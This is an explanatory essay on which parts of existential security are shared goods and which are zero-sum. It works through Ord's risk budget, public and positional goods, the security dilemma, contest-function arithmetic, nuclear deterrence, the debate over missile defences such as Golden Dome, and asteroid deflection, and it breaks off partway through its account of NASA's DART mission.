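# Which parts of existential security are shared and which are zero-sum

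## What are existential security, shared goods and zero-sum security?

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is low and stays low. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the term its current meaning in *The Precipice* (2020). Reaching existential security would take many kinds of protection, such as telescopes that find asteroids, vaccines against new diseases, methods for keeping powerful AI systems under human control, and arrangements that keep nuclear-armed states from war. Some of these protect everyone at once, whoever pays for them. Others protect one state by giving it an advantage over another, which then has reason to feel less safe. Economists have terms for the first situation and scholars of international relations have terms for the second, and it is easy to apply the wrong set.

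### Low risk that stays low

Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also count. A war or plague that killed hundreds of millions of people would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild.

A calculation of Ord's shows why the words "stays low" matter. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces it along with his main passages on the subject. Suppose humanity brings existential risk down to 1 per cent per century and keeps it there. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000. On average the catastrophe arrives after 100 centuries, which Ord points out is only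 5 per cent of the time humanity has already lasted. Suppose instead that each century's risk is a tenth smaller than the one before: 1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on. These risks add up to 10 per cent, so the total risk over all time cannot exceed that. Multiplying the survival chances together gives a chance of surviving indefinitely of a little over 90 per cent.

Ord thinks such a steady fall may be easier than it sounds. Some work, such as building institutions that study these risks, reduces risk in every later century, so constant effort could produce falling risk. The number of dangerous new technologies to discover may also be limited. The forum post adds that risk need not fall forever if it starts out tiny. A constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years. That is far below any level of risk now in prospect, so the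 practical advice stays the same.

Either way, what counts is the total over all of the future, and Ord accordingly speaks of a "risk budget" that each generation draws on and none can refill. (The political scientist Nathan Sears uses "existential security" in another sense, for an approach to security policy that puts the survival of humanity at its centre. The two ideas are related, but Ord's is a state of the world and Sears's is a way of making policy.)

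### What kind of good is it?

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable when its owner can keep people from using it. A loaf of bread is both. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for the research institute Resources for the Future, the economist Scott Barrett gives national defence as an example of a good that is neither. Protecting one citizen leaves no less protection for others, and the armed forces cannot defend a country while leaving out one household in it. Economists call a good that is both nonrival and nonexcludable a public good. Other goods are rival but not excludable, or excludable but not rival, which makes four kinds in all.

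| | Excludable | Nonexcludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a loaf of bread, a dose of a scarce medicine | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| Nonrival | Club good: an encrypted television channel, a missile-warning feed for allies only | Public good: the beam of a lighthouse, an asteroid that misses the Earth |

Existential security is a public good, like a lighthouse. If humanity survives this century, everyone then alive benefits, including people who opposed every measure that brought it about, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The risk budget is a common-pool resource, like an overfished sea. A laboratory that runs an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying humanity uses up part of the budget, leaving less for everyone else, and without a world authority nobody can reliably stop it.

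People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Governments get around this within a country by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to do the same between countries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk is a global public good, and that the world will therefore supply too little of it. He added that the problem is worse because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay now, however much they might be willing to.

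Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, restated the argument in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He argues that the unborn cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*). This means that at any level *M* of effort to reduce the risk, a little more effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes it. Suppose a country has a twentieth of the world's population and spends only on its own people's behalf. If a measure benefits everyone on Earth equally, that country will reject it unless its worldwide benefit is at least twenty times its cost.

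Part of this argument depends on caring about people not yet born, as Leigh acknowledges. Philosophers who hold a strict person-affecting view think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists, so people who never come into being lose nothing. On that view, the gap between generations drops out of the argument, but the free-riding between countries remains. The stakes for people now alive are still large. Leigh cites a model of existential risk from AI by the economist Charles Jones, in which spending 1 per cent of GDP every year is worthwhile under some assumptions even with no weight on later generations. In Jones's baseline calibration for a purely selfish generation, the figure is above 8 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed chance of disaster. But if they are even roughly right, the absence of future people from today's decisions is only part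 of the explanation, and living people are also failing to protect themselves.

Leigh adds that a firm or state that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the reward, in profit or strategic advantage, while the benefits of investing in defence spill over to rivals. Because the protection would be shared, competitors have a motive to hold back from protective work.

### Standing on tiptoe

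Other goods are worth having largely because other people lack them. The economist Fred Hirsch named these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His examples include a Rembrandt painting and an elite private education. He contrasted them with material goods such as flushing toilets and decent food, which are just as useful to their owner when everybody else has them too. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, Hirsch argued that no amount of economic growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction or leadership positions, because growth does not create more places at the top. *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), from the Israeli think tank Shaharit, compares the problem to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe to see. It also offers some evidence, reporting that people who become richer than those around them become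 happier, while whole Western societies that become richer do not.

*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (Lee, 2016) argues that Hirsch's definition of positional goods is much too broad, using college education as its main example. Hirsch had observed that as degrees became common, employers began to require them for jobs that school-leavers used to get. That is a real positional effect, but a degree may also teach someone to build a safe bridge, and the bridge is no less safe when there are many other engineers. Most goods have both positional and non-positional benefits, so it is better to identify the positional part of a good than to classify the whole good as one or the other.

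Security is partly positional. A state that is safe because its army is stronger than its neighbour's has something the neighbour cannot have at the same time. People often call such a contest zero-sum, meaning that the parties' gains and losses always add up to the same total. This is true of relative position, since whatever rank one side gains the other loses, but it is usually not true of the contest as a whole, because competing uses up resources. Suppose that military superiority is worth 20 to the state that has it and inferiority is worth −20 to the other, that equality is worth nothing to either, and that arming costs a state 10. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

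| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |
| A arms | +10, −20 | −10, −10 |

Whatever B does, A is 10 better off arming than not arming, and the same holds for B. Both therefore arm, and each loses 10 without gaining an advantage over the other. The contest is negative-sum because the parties together finish with less than they had.

The choice of word matters because the sides in a strictly zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate about, since any change that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. In the table, however, both sides would be better off agreeing not to arm, if each could be sure that the other was keeping to the agreement. The case for agreement is stronger if arming also raises the chance of a war that ends civilisation. A state can then gain positional security while everybody, itself included, loses existential security.

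### When a nonrival good threatens the neighbours

National defence is a textbook public good. An army protects every citizen at once, and protecting one more person does not reduce the protection of the others. But the same army can cross the border, so it also frightens people in other countries. The term "nonrival" covers only how protection is shared within a country, so we can't infer from it how the army affects people outside.

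In 1950, the political scientist John Herz named the resulting trap the security dilemma. Where no common authority keeps the peace, each group builds up power because it fears the others. This gives the others more to fear, so they do the same, although none of them may want a fight. The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), and he saw no prospect that leaders would escape the mutual suspicion. In *A World Restored*, as quoted on Killian's personal web page, Henry Kissinger described the extreme case of a power that nothing can reassure, whose desire for absolute security "means absolute insecurity for all the others".

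So it takes two tests to tell whether a protection is shared, in the sense that one party can have it without making any other party less safe. One may call them the scarcity test and the threat test:

- Scarcity: does A's use leave less for B?
- Threat: does A's protection change what A can do to B?

Something can pass both tests, fail only one, or fail both. A network of earthquake sensors passes both, since it takes nothing from the neighbours and does not threaten them. A dose of vaccine in a shortage fails the scarcity test because somebody else goes without, but it gives the patient no power over that person. A large army of conscripts fails the threat test, though it uses up nothing that the neighbour needs for an army of its own. Advanced computer chips can fail both tests when factories cannot make enough for every buyer and the buyers include rival armed forces.

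The threat test is the harder one to apply, because "what A can do to B" has to include what A can do without suffering retaliation. Missile defence is the standard example. If fear of retaliation was keeping A from attacking, a good enough shield removes that fear and makes B less safe, even though A has acquired no new offensive weapon. The result also depends on who B is, since an army that alarms a rival may reassure an ally. Technology matters too. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, divided the dilemma into four cases, according to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell the two apart.

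### Outcome, knowledge, instruments

Many disagreements over whether a protection is shared come from confusing the outcome people want, the knowledge of how to achieve it, and the instruments used to achieve it.

The eradication of smallpox is a useful example because its benefits were clearly shared, while the resources used to achieve it were not. When the campaign began, Barrett writes, smallpox killed more than a million people a year, nearly all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained, because they could stop giving a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. One country's freedom from smallpox does not reduce another's. But each dose could go to only one person, and each nurse could work in only one village at a time. Had doses run short, governments could have fought bitterly over them while agreeing that eradication would benefit everyone.

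Knowledge lies in between. A method for making a vaccine is fully nonrival, because a thousand factories can use it as easily as one. But secrecy or patents can exclude people from using it, so in practice it can become a club good. Knowledge may also fail the threat test where the outcome passes it easily. The Australian Treasury lecture gives the example of better biological modelling, which can help people design both vaccines and pathogens.

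Separating the layers resolves some apparent contradictions. If one person calls protection against pandemics a global public good and another calls it a scramble in which the rich push to the front, both can be right, the first about the outcome and the second about doses. Similarly, the claim that AI safety is a global public good may be true of survival and of a published safety method, but not of the computing power that both safety researchers and weapons designers want.

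Even at the outcome layer, the shared interest in existential security has an exception. Everyone benefits from avoiding extinction, because it would spare nobody. But Ord's definition also includes unrecoverable dystopia, and a regime that expected to rule such a world forever would not see preventing it as a benefit. Almost everyone shares an interest in preventing that outcome, but the exceptions may be the people with the power to bring it about.

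### Best shots, weakest links and sums

Knowing that a good is public does not yet settle who has to act. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that his colleagues had simply assumed that individual contributions add up. Sometimes they do. But there are other ways for a total to emerge from its parts, and he set out two of them with their own rules. If person *i* contributes *x*ᵢ and *X* is the amount that everybody ends up enjoying, the three rules are:

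- Summation: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = the smallest of the *x*ᵢ
- Best shot: *X* = the largest of the *x*ᵢ

With contributions of 5, 3 and 1, the group gets 9 under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

An apartment building has all three kinds of shared good. The tenants' contributions to a new roof add up, and it doesn't matter whose money pays for which tile. The lock on the street door is a weakest-link good, because if one tenant leaves the door open at night, the building is unprotected even if all the others lock it. When the boiler fails, the building needs one person who knows how to restart it, and the second-best mechanic adds nothing.

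These rules create different incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, a tenant who slackens lowers the result for himself as well as everyone else, so he gains little by leaving the work to others. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts, so all but one person have a reason to do nothing, and the one who acts weighs only his own benefit. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary groups come closer to the right amount of a weakest-link good than of a summation good, and fall further short on a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where participants contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction under all three rules. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's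 survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

Barrett applied the distinction to countries. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, and limiting climate change depends on the sum of what all countries do. He is confident that deflection would be funded, because a single country would find it worth paying for the whole job alone. Hirshleifer's view seems to be the opposite, since a lone supplier who counts only his own gain will generally do less than the group would like. The two views are compatible because the stakes in Barrett's example are so high. He imagines astronomers who know that a massive asteroid will strike in 25 years, so one country's own gain is large enough to cover the entire cost. If the danger were vaguer, this would not be guaranteed.

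In the weakest-link case, willingness to contribute may not be enough. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox if it had to start today. Under this rule, as Hirshleifer put it, each participant has a veto on the total. A state that is too poor or broken to contribute may block the good without meaning to, and a hostile state can demand something in return for its cooperation. With a best-shot good, whoever can supply it decides alone when and how to do so, and if the instrument fails the threat test, everyone else has to rely on that party's restraint.

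## Why does one country's security against a rival come at the rival's expense?

Restraint is hardest to rely on between two states that might go to war with each other. Simple arithmetic separates the part of their security they compete for from the part they share.

### The odds of winning and the odds of war

Suppose countries A and B have forces *a* and *b*, and A's chance of winning a war between them is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which economists call a contest function. The forces could be tanks, warheads, or the military side of a lead in AI. If each country has 100 units, A's chance is 0.5. If A doubles its forces to 200, its chance rises to 0.67 and B's falls to 0.33. If B then doubles its forces too, both chances return to 0.5, but each country is paying twice as much.

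The formula also gives a rough idea of how much force each side will buy. Suppose victory is worth 400 and a unit of force costs 1. Each side keeps adding units as long as the next one raises its expected winnings by more than it costs, so both stop at 100. Together they have spent 200, half the value of the prize, and their odds are even, as they would have been with one unit each.

Most of the time there is no war, so the chance of war, *w*, has to come in as well. Count a state as secure if there is no war or if there is one and it wins. Then

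- A's security = (1 − *w*) + *wp*
- B's security = (1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *p*)

The two countries' security adds up to 2 − *w*. This total does not depend on the balance of forces, so a change in *p* only moves security from one side to the other. The chance of prevailing is therefore zero-sum, while avoiding war is a shared benefit, because a fall in *w* raises the total. The numbers in the table are invented.

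| | Chance of war | A's security | B's security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 100 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| A doubles, risk of war unchanged | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| A doubles, risk of war doubles | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| B matches A, risk stays high | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| A doubles and this deters B | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the third row, A has twice B's forces but is less safe than when the two were equal. A's security is one minus the chance of a war that it loses. Doubling its forces cuts its chance of losing a war by a third, so A comes out ahead only if the risk of war stays below 0.15. In the last row, A's new strength deters B from an attack it had been considering, which leaves even B safer than before. People who favour a military build-up and people who fear one can therefore agree on the algebra but disagree about which way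 *w* will move, which the contest function doesn't determine.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares this formula with an alternative. In the formula's general version, *a* and *b* each have an exponent, which measures how decisive numbers are. With an exponent of 3, A's 200 against 100 gives it a chance of 0.89 instead of 0.67. But whatever the exponent, peace without arms can never last under this kind of formula, because if neither side has any forces, a single soldier lifts his country's chance from a half to a certainty.

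Hirshleifer's alternative bases the outcome on the difference between the two forces, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*))), where *k* measures how much each extra unit of force counts. Under this formula, an unarmed side keeps some chance of saving something, as happens in real wars when victors tire or the losers have somewhere to hide. In his example, where the prize is worth 100 and *k* is 0.04, the first unit of force adds no more than it costs, so two unarmed states have no reason to start arming. Whether the model predicts an arms race therefore depends partly on which formula it uses.

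A larger omission is the damage that war does to the victor, which the arithmetic treats as perfectly secure. An essay from a University of California research institute, IGCC (2025), describes war as a bargaining failure, since fighting does so much damage to both sides that some deal must exist which both would prefer. Suppose the winner keeps only a share *v* of what it had. The two countries' security then adds up to 2 − 2*w* + *wv*, and as *v* approaches zero, each side's security approaches 1 − *w*, however strong its forces are. In an all-out nuclear war *v* would be very small, so the rivals have almost no security to gain at each other's expense, and both would lose a great deal if such a war broke out.

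The model also takes *w* as given, though in reality it depends on fear and on whether the side that shoots first gains an advantage. A stronger state can also extract concessions by threats without fighting, so being stronger than a rival has value even in peacetime. Finally, the formula treats each unit of force as equally useful for invading and for resisting invasion, although fortresses are less useful for invading than bombers are.

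### Attack, defence and whether anyone can tell them apart

Jervis built his four cases on that difference. He defined offence as having the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend its own. The definition covers both whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces now in hand.

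The cost of offsetting a rival's new forces matters most in arms races. If each side can offset one new unit with half a unit of its own, and A adds 10 units, B responds with 5 and A with 2.5. The additions keep shrinking and total about 20 units. If offsetting one unit takes one and a half, the additions run 10, 15, 22.5 and keep growing. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, because a state that expects to lose its forces if it waits may attack a neighbour it has no quarrel with.

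Jervis's other variable is whether observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. When they can, a state can buy protection that threatens nobody and can also recognise a neighbour that is preparing to invade. Some defences are fairly clear examples, such as fortresses, which cannot be moved into another country, and Russia's unusually broad railway gauge, which slowed down any invader. Other cases are harder to judge. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles looked purely defensive, but its 1973 attack on Israel would have been impossible without them. Germany's fortifications in the 1930s protected its western border while it moved against its neighbours to the east. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over the distinction at length, and some concluded that only the owner's intentions mattered. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied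 that practical people could still see that many weapons were well to one side, even without a fine line between the two kinds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell the two apart** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close, as its leaders saw it. | A milder dilemma, in which both sides can often be safe enough. Jervis puts most of history here. |
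| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but an aggressor may succeed. An example would be rivals relying on missile submarines that each can find. | Doubly stable. An example would be rivals relying on missile submarines that neither can find. |

Europe before 1914 shows how much it matters whether states believe attack or defence has the advantage. Bismarck's wars had been short, with small losses for the winner, so generals expected whoever moved first to win the next one, and governments hurried to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis thinks the doubly stable case was available all along, because France, and even Germany with enemies on both sides, could have made themselves secure behind strong defences.

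Rivals can also try to change their circumstances so that one's security comes less at the other's expense. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Each could then defend its home waters but would have struggled to attack the other's. The arrangement depended on both countries being content with roughly what they had, so it could not survive Japan's later drive for an empire in Asia.

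### How two nuclear rivals can both be fairly safe

Jervis explains why nuclear weapons need not create the worst of the four cases, even though nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack. Suppose B has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive any attack to destroy the attacker in return. A then has no reason to attack, however many of B's weapons it could hit. A can be secure in the same way at the same time, because B's ability to retaliate doesn't weaken A's.

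This kind of security is also cheap. Jervis writes that in the 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Neither side has to match every weapon the other builds, because it can spend much less on hiding or hardening its own. Neither side gains by shooting first in a crisis, either.

Whether one country's weapons threaten its rival's depends on their type. Missile submarines are poor at finding other missile submarines, so A can build more of them without endangering B's. Land-based missiles that carry several accurate warheads do threaten the rival's missiles. If one missile carries ten warheads and it takes two to destroy a silo, it can destroy five enemy missiles, so whoever fires first gains an advantage.

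Critics in the 1970s argued that nuclear superiority could matter even when both sides could retaliate. If other countries saw a larger arsenal as a sign of greater resolve, the side with more missiles would win political contests. That side might also fight a slow nuclear war, destroying military targets while keeping enough weapons in reserve to deter an attack on its own cities. Jervis answered that both dangers rested on beliefs, which American officials had largely created by talking as if superiority mattered. But he accepted that if leaders came to think in terms of limited strikes, the weapons needed to protect the existing order would again look like those needed to overturn it.

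Mutual retaliation makes rivals only fairly safe, because it makes deliberate attack irrational but does nothing to stop a false alarm or a commander who loses control. If the chance of nuclear war were one in a thousand each year, it would be nearly 10 per cent over a century. Two rivals can therefore be quite safe from deliberate attack by each other while exposing everybody, including countries with no part in the quarrel, to the risk of nuclear war.

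### Do states care who gains more?

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that states have good reason to keep competing. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that there is no world government, that every great power has some ability to attack, and that no state can be sure what another intends now or will intend later. He argues that a state that wants to survive under these conditions should take opportunities to become stronger than its rivals when the likely losses are acceptable, and that it is safest when it dominates its own region. He does not think nuclear weapons change this, because states still compete over conventional forces and seek nuclear superiority when it seems within reach.

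In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a realist critique of the view that international institutions can help states work together, Joseph Grieco argued that a state may turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its partner more, since the partner could later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a trade deal is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. If *k* is 0.5, A values the deal at 2 and signs. If *k* is 2, A values it at −1 and refuses, even though the deal would have made it richer.

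The argument then depends on what determines *k*. According to *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991), earlier writers had generally traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell's model instead explains states' concern for relative gains by the constraints they face, chiefly how much harm they would suffer by fighting. If war would do little harm, a partner that pulls ahead may use its lead to attack, so A has to ask who is gaining more. If war would be ruinous, B can't use its extra 2 to conquer A, and A can safely take its 3. On this reasoning, secure second-strike forces should make nuclear rivals worry less about relative gains. States should also worry less when there are many of them, because one that refuses an unequal deal with B falls behind C and D, which accept theirs.

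Charles Glaser, himself a realist, answered more directly in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He accepted that states must look after themselves but denied that this always favours competition. Arming is also risky, since a state may lose the arms race or frighten its rival into war. A rival that feels safe has less reason to attack, so a state can gain from its rival's security. The third row of the table above shows a simple version of his point.

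Glaser's argument is strongest where a state can show by its choice of weapons that it plans no attack. Mearsheimer still has a point about the future, as Jervis concedes when he writes that leaders cannot bind their successors to peaceful policies. Powell's answer seems to me the most useful of the three because it gives a condition one can check. Missile defence matters so much in this debate because it might change that condition by making nuclear war look less destructive to one side.

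### How a shield can threaten

A shield threatens a rival by weakening its ability to retaliate, and even a leaky one can do this. Suppose, again only for illustration, that B has 300 warheads, that A's shield stops 80 per cent of whatever arrives, and that a surprise attack by A would destroy all but 30 of B's warheads.

| Warheads that land on A | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
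| B attacks first with all 300 | 300 | 60 |
| B retaliates with the 30 that survive A's attack | 30 | 6 |

The shield would not protect A from an attack by B, because 60 warheads would still get through and wreck the country. It would work far better against the forces B had left after A struck first. A's leaders could never be sure that only six warheads would get through, and even six could kill millions. But B's planners have to consider that A might accept that risk in a desperate crisis, or threaten to. In Jervis's terms, nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meanings of offense and defense, so anything that could protect a population from retaliation counts as offensive.

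To land 30 warheads after a first strike, B now needs 150 to survive. If only a tenth of its force would survive, it could expand its arsenal from 300 warheads to 1,500. Or it could move more of its weapons to submarines and mobile launchers, so that half of the 300 would survive. The cheapest response may be to keep missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack, but that makes a war by mistake more likely and leaves A less safe as well.

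### From the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Soviet leaders at first rejected this reasoning. When US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pressed for limits on missile defences at a 1967 summit, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defensive weapons save lives and that offensive ones were the problem. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union protected Moscow, while the United States protected a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months. Jervis notes that some arms controllers opposed defences for cities but favoured them for missile fields, because protecting missiles preserves the ability to retaliate and leaves the other side's deterrent intact.

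President Ronald Reagan reopened the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He admitted in the speech announcing it that a shield combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and he later offered to share the technology with Moscow, but Soviet leaders were not reassured. At a 1986 summit in Reykjavik, the two sides came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether to confine the programme to the laboratory. Reagan's arms-control adviser Paul Nitze proposed deploying a shield only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the warheads to defeat it, a test that resembles Jervis's question about money. The initiative never produced a system that met this test.

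President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying the danger now came from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and the two countries signed a new treaty reducing their deployed warheads that year. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a manoeuvring hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and described them as a response to American missile defences. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos.

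It is hard to say how much of this the American shield caused, because Russia also had ageing missiles to replace and China was becoming a great power with a small arsenal. In Squassoni's essay collection *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021), Laura Grego argues that Russia and China may tailor their nuclear forces to US missile defences, while there is little evidence that the defences have dissuaded states such as North Korea from building missiles. The United States had only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, too few to blunt a Russian retaliation. If the shield did drive Russian planning, Russia was probably concerned about how it might develop.

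In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against every kind of missile attack, including those by major powers. Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement that May. The first stage is much narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would link existing systems by 2028 to guard against a small hostile state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

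Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carries out Trump's order. The two figures probably describe different systems, but outsiders can't easily check because the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office. Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to come through. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, a Congressional Research Service report of 4 November included the question of how Russia and China might respond.

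The most disputed component is a network of interceptors in orbit. Guetlein announced in August that 12 companies had passed a first round of ground tests. Later in the year the Pentagon dropped several firms from parts of the contest, including SpaceX from software to coordinate the satellites, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report relaying Bloomberg. The budget office thinks the orbital network alone could cost more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with it if the price is unacceptable. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, question both its cost and the need for it.

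Defending leaders against a decapitation strike is, on its own, among the less threatening uses of a shield because, like defending missile silos, it protects the ability to retaliate. The problem for Russia and China is that the same sensors and interceptors could later cover cities, as Trump's order requires.

### Can a shield be small enough to be harmless?

Supporters of limited shields say that the worry applies to small arsenals but not to large ones. A real shield has a limited number of interceptors, so it stops up to a certain number of warheads rather than a fixed percentage of them. If a shield could stop 100 warheads and 1,000 Russian warheads survived an American first strike, 900 would still land, and no president would be any more tempted to attack. The same shield might stop everything North Korea could send.

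War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* describes the attacks such a system would have to face. A single missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads, and a limited coercive strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. A Russian submarine acting without authority could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles with several warheads each.

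The strongest argument for missile defense is that it protects against accidents. If Russia launched a missile by mistake, it too would be better off if the United States shot the missile down, because the United States might otherwise retaliate. A shield that could stop only one missile would be very close to shared protection.

The case is weaker for China. A shield that can stop 100 warheads would barely matter to Russia but could be decisive against B, which has 30 left after a first strike. China has several hundred warheads, but outsiders don't know how many would survive a first strike, so it is unclear whether China is more like Russia or B. Chinese planners must also allow for what the shield could become over the decades that a new submarine or silo field will be in service. A shield sized for the largest attacks on the War on the Rocks list would be hard to distinguish from one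 sized for China's retaliation.

Missile defence may not work well enough to threaten a rival. According to the War on the Rocks analysis, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on it over about seven decades without showing that any of its systems could stop even one missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. But a rival can't count on a defence failing and may add warheads just in case. The defence's owner could then end up with cities as exposed as before and a larger arsenal pointed at them.

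### The quarrel over shelters

Civil defence led to the same argument during the Cold War. A shelter programme that halves the deaths from each warhead weakens retaliation about as much as a shield that stops half the warheads, so Jervis groups passive defences for cities with active ones. In the 1970s some American analysts took Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as evidence that Moscow meant to survive and win a nuclear war. In a 1978 study, the CIA accepted that the programme was real but doubted that it would embolden Soviet leaders to run a greater risk of war.

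Supporters of American shelters replied that deterrence might fail by accident, and that a government ought to save the people it can. Herman Kahn, the best-known of them, also thought that the Soviet Union would take an American threat to defend Europe with nuclear weapons more seriously if Americans had some prospect of surviving Soviet retaliation. The critics were objecting to this same effect, that a population able to survive retaliation gives its government more freedom to threaten.

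Switzerland built shelter places for nearly its whole population, and no neighbour treated them as a threat, because the country had no nuclear weapons that the shelters could make safer to use. Timing also matters, because shelters that a country builds over 20 years give nobody a reason to attack immediately. Evacuating cities during a crisis, which American planners considered in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could look like the last step before a first strike, and would leave the other side a few days to decide whether to attack first.

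## Does everyone benefit when one country guards against asteroids and other natural hazards?

Unlike a rival state, an asteroid does not respond to defences. If one country finds and deflects an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole Earth, every other country is safer too. Deflection is a best-shot good, meaning the outcome depends on the most capable single effort, so one competent space agency is enough.

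Barrett expects a single country to pay for deflecting an asteroid that is known to be coming, but a large country has reason to spend money even before anyone has found one. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994) estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people wherever it fell. Such impacts happen roughly every 500,000 years, an average of about 3,000 deaths a year. The United States has some 4 per cent of the world's people, so its share is about 120 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, close to the figure American regulators use, preventing them would be worth $1.2 billion a year to the United States alone. The telescope survey that Sagan and Ostro considered a reasonable precaution would have cost $300 million in total. Astronomers have since found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth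 asteroids a kilometre or more across, though probably no more than half of those over 140 metres.

### What DART did

On 26 September 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a danger to the Earth. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* that NASA chose a pair because telescopes on the ground could then measure the change in orbit. The pair dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes into the other's shadow, and the timing of the dips gives the length of the orbit. DART struck Dimorphos head-on, which slowed it and dropped it into a tighter, quicker orbit.

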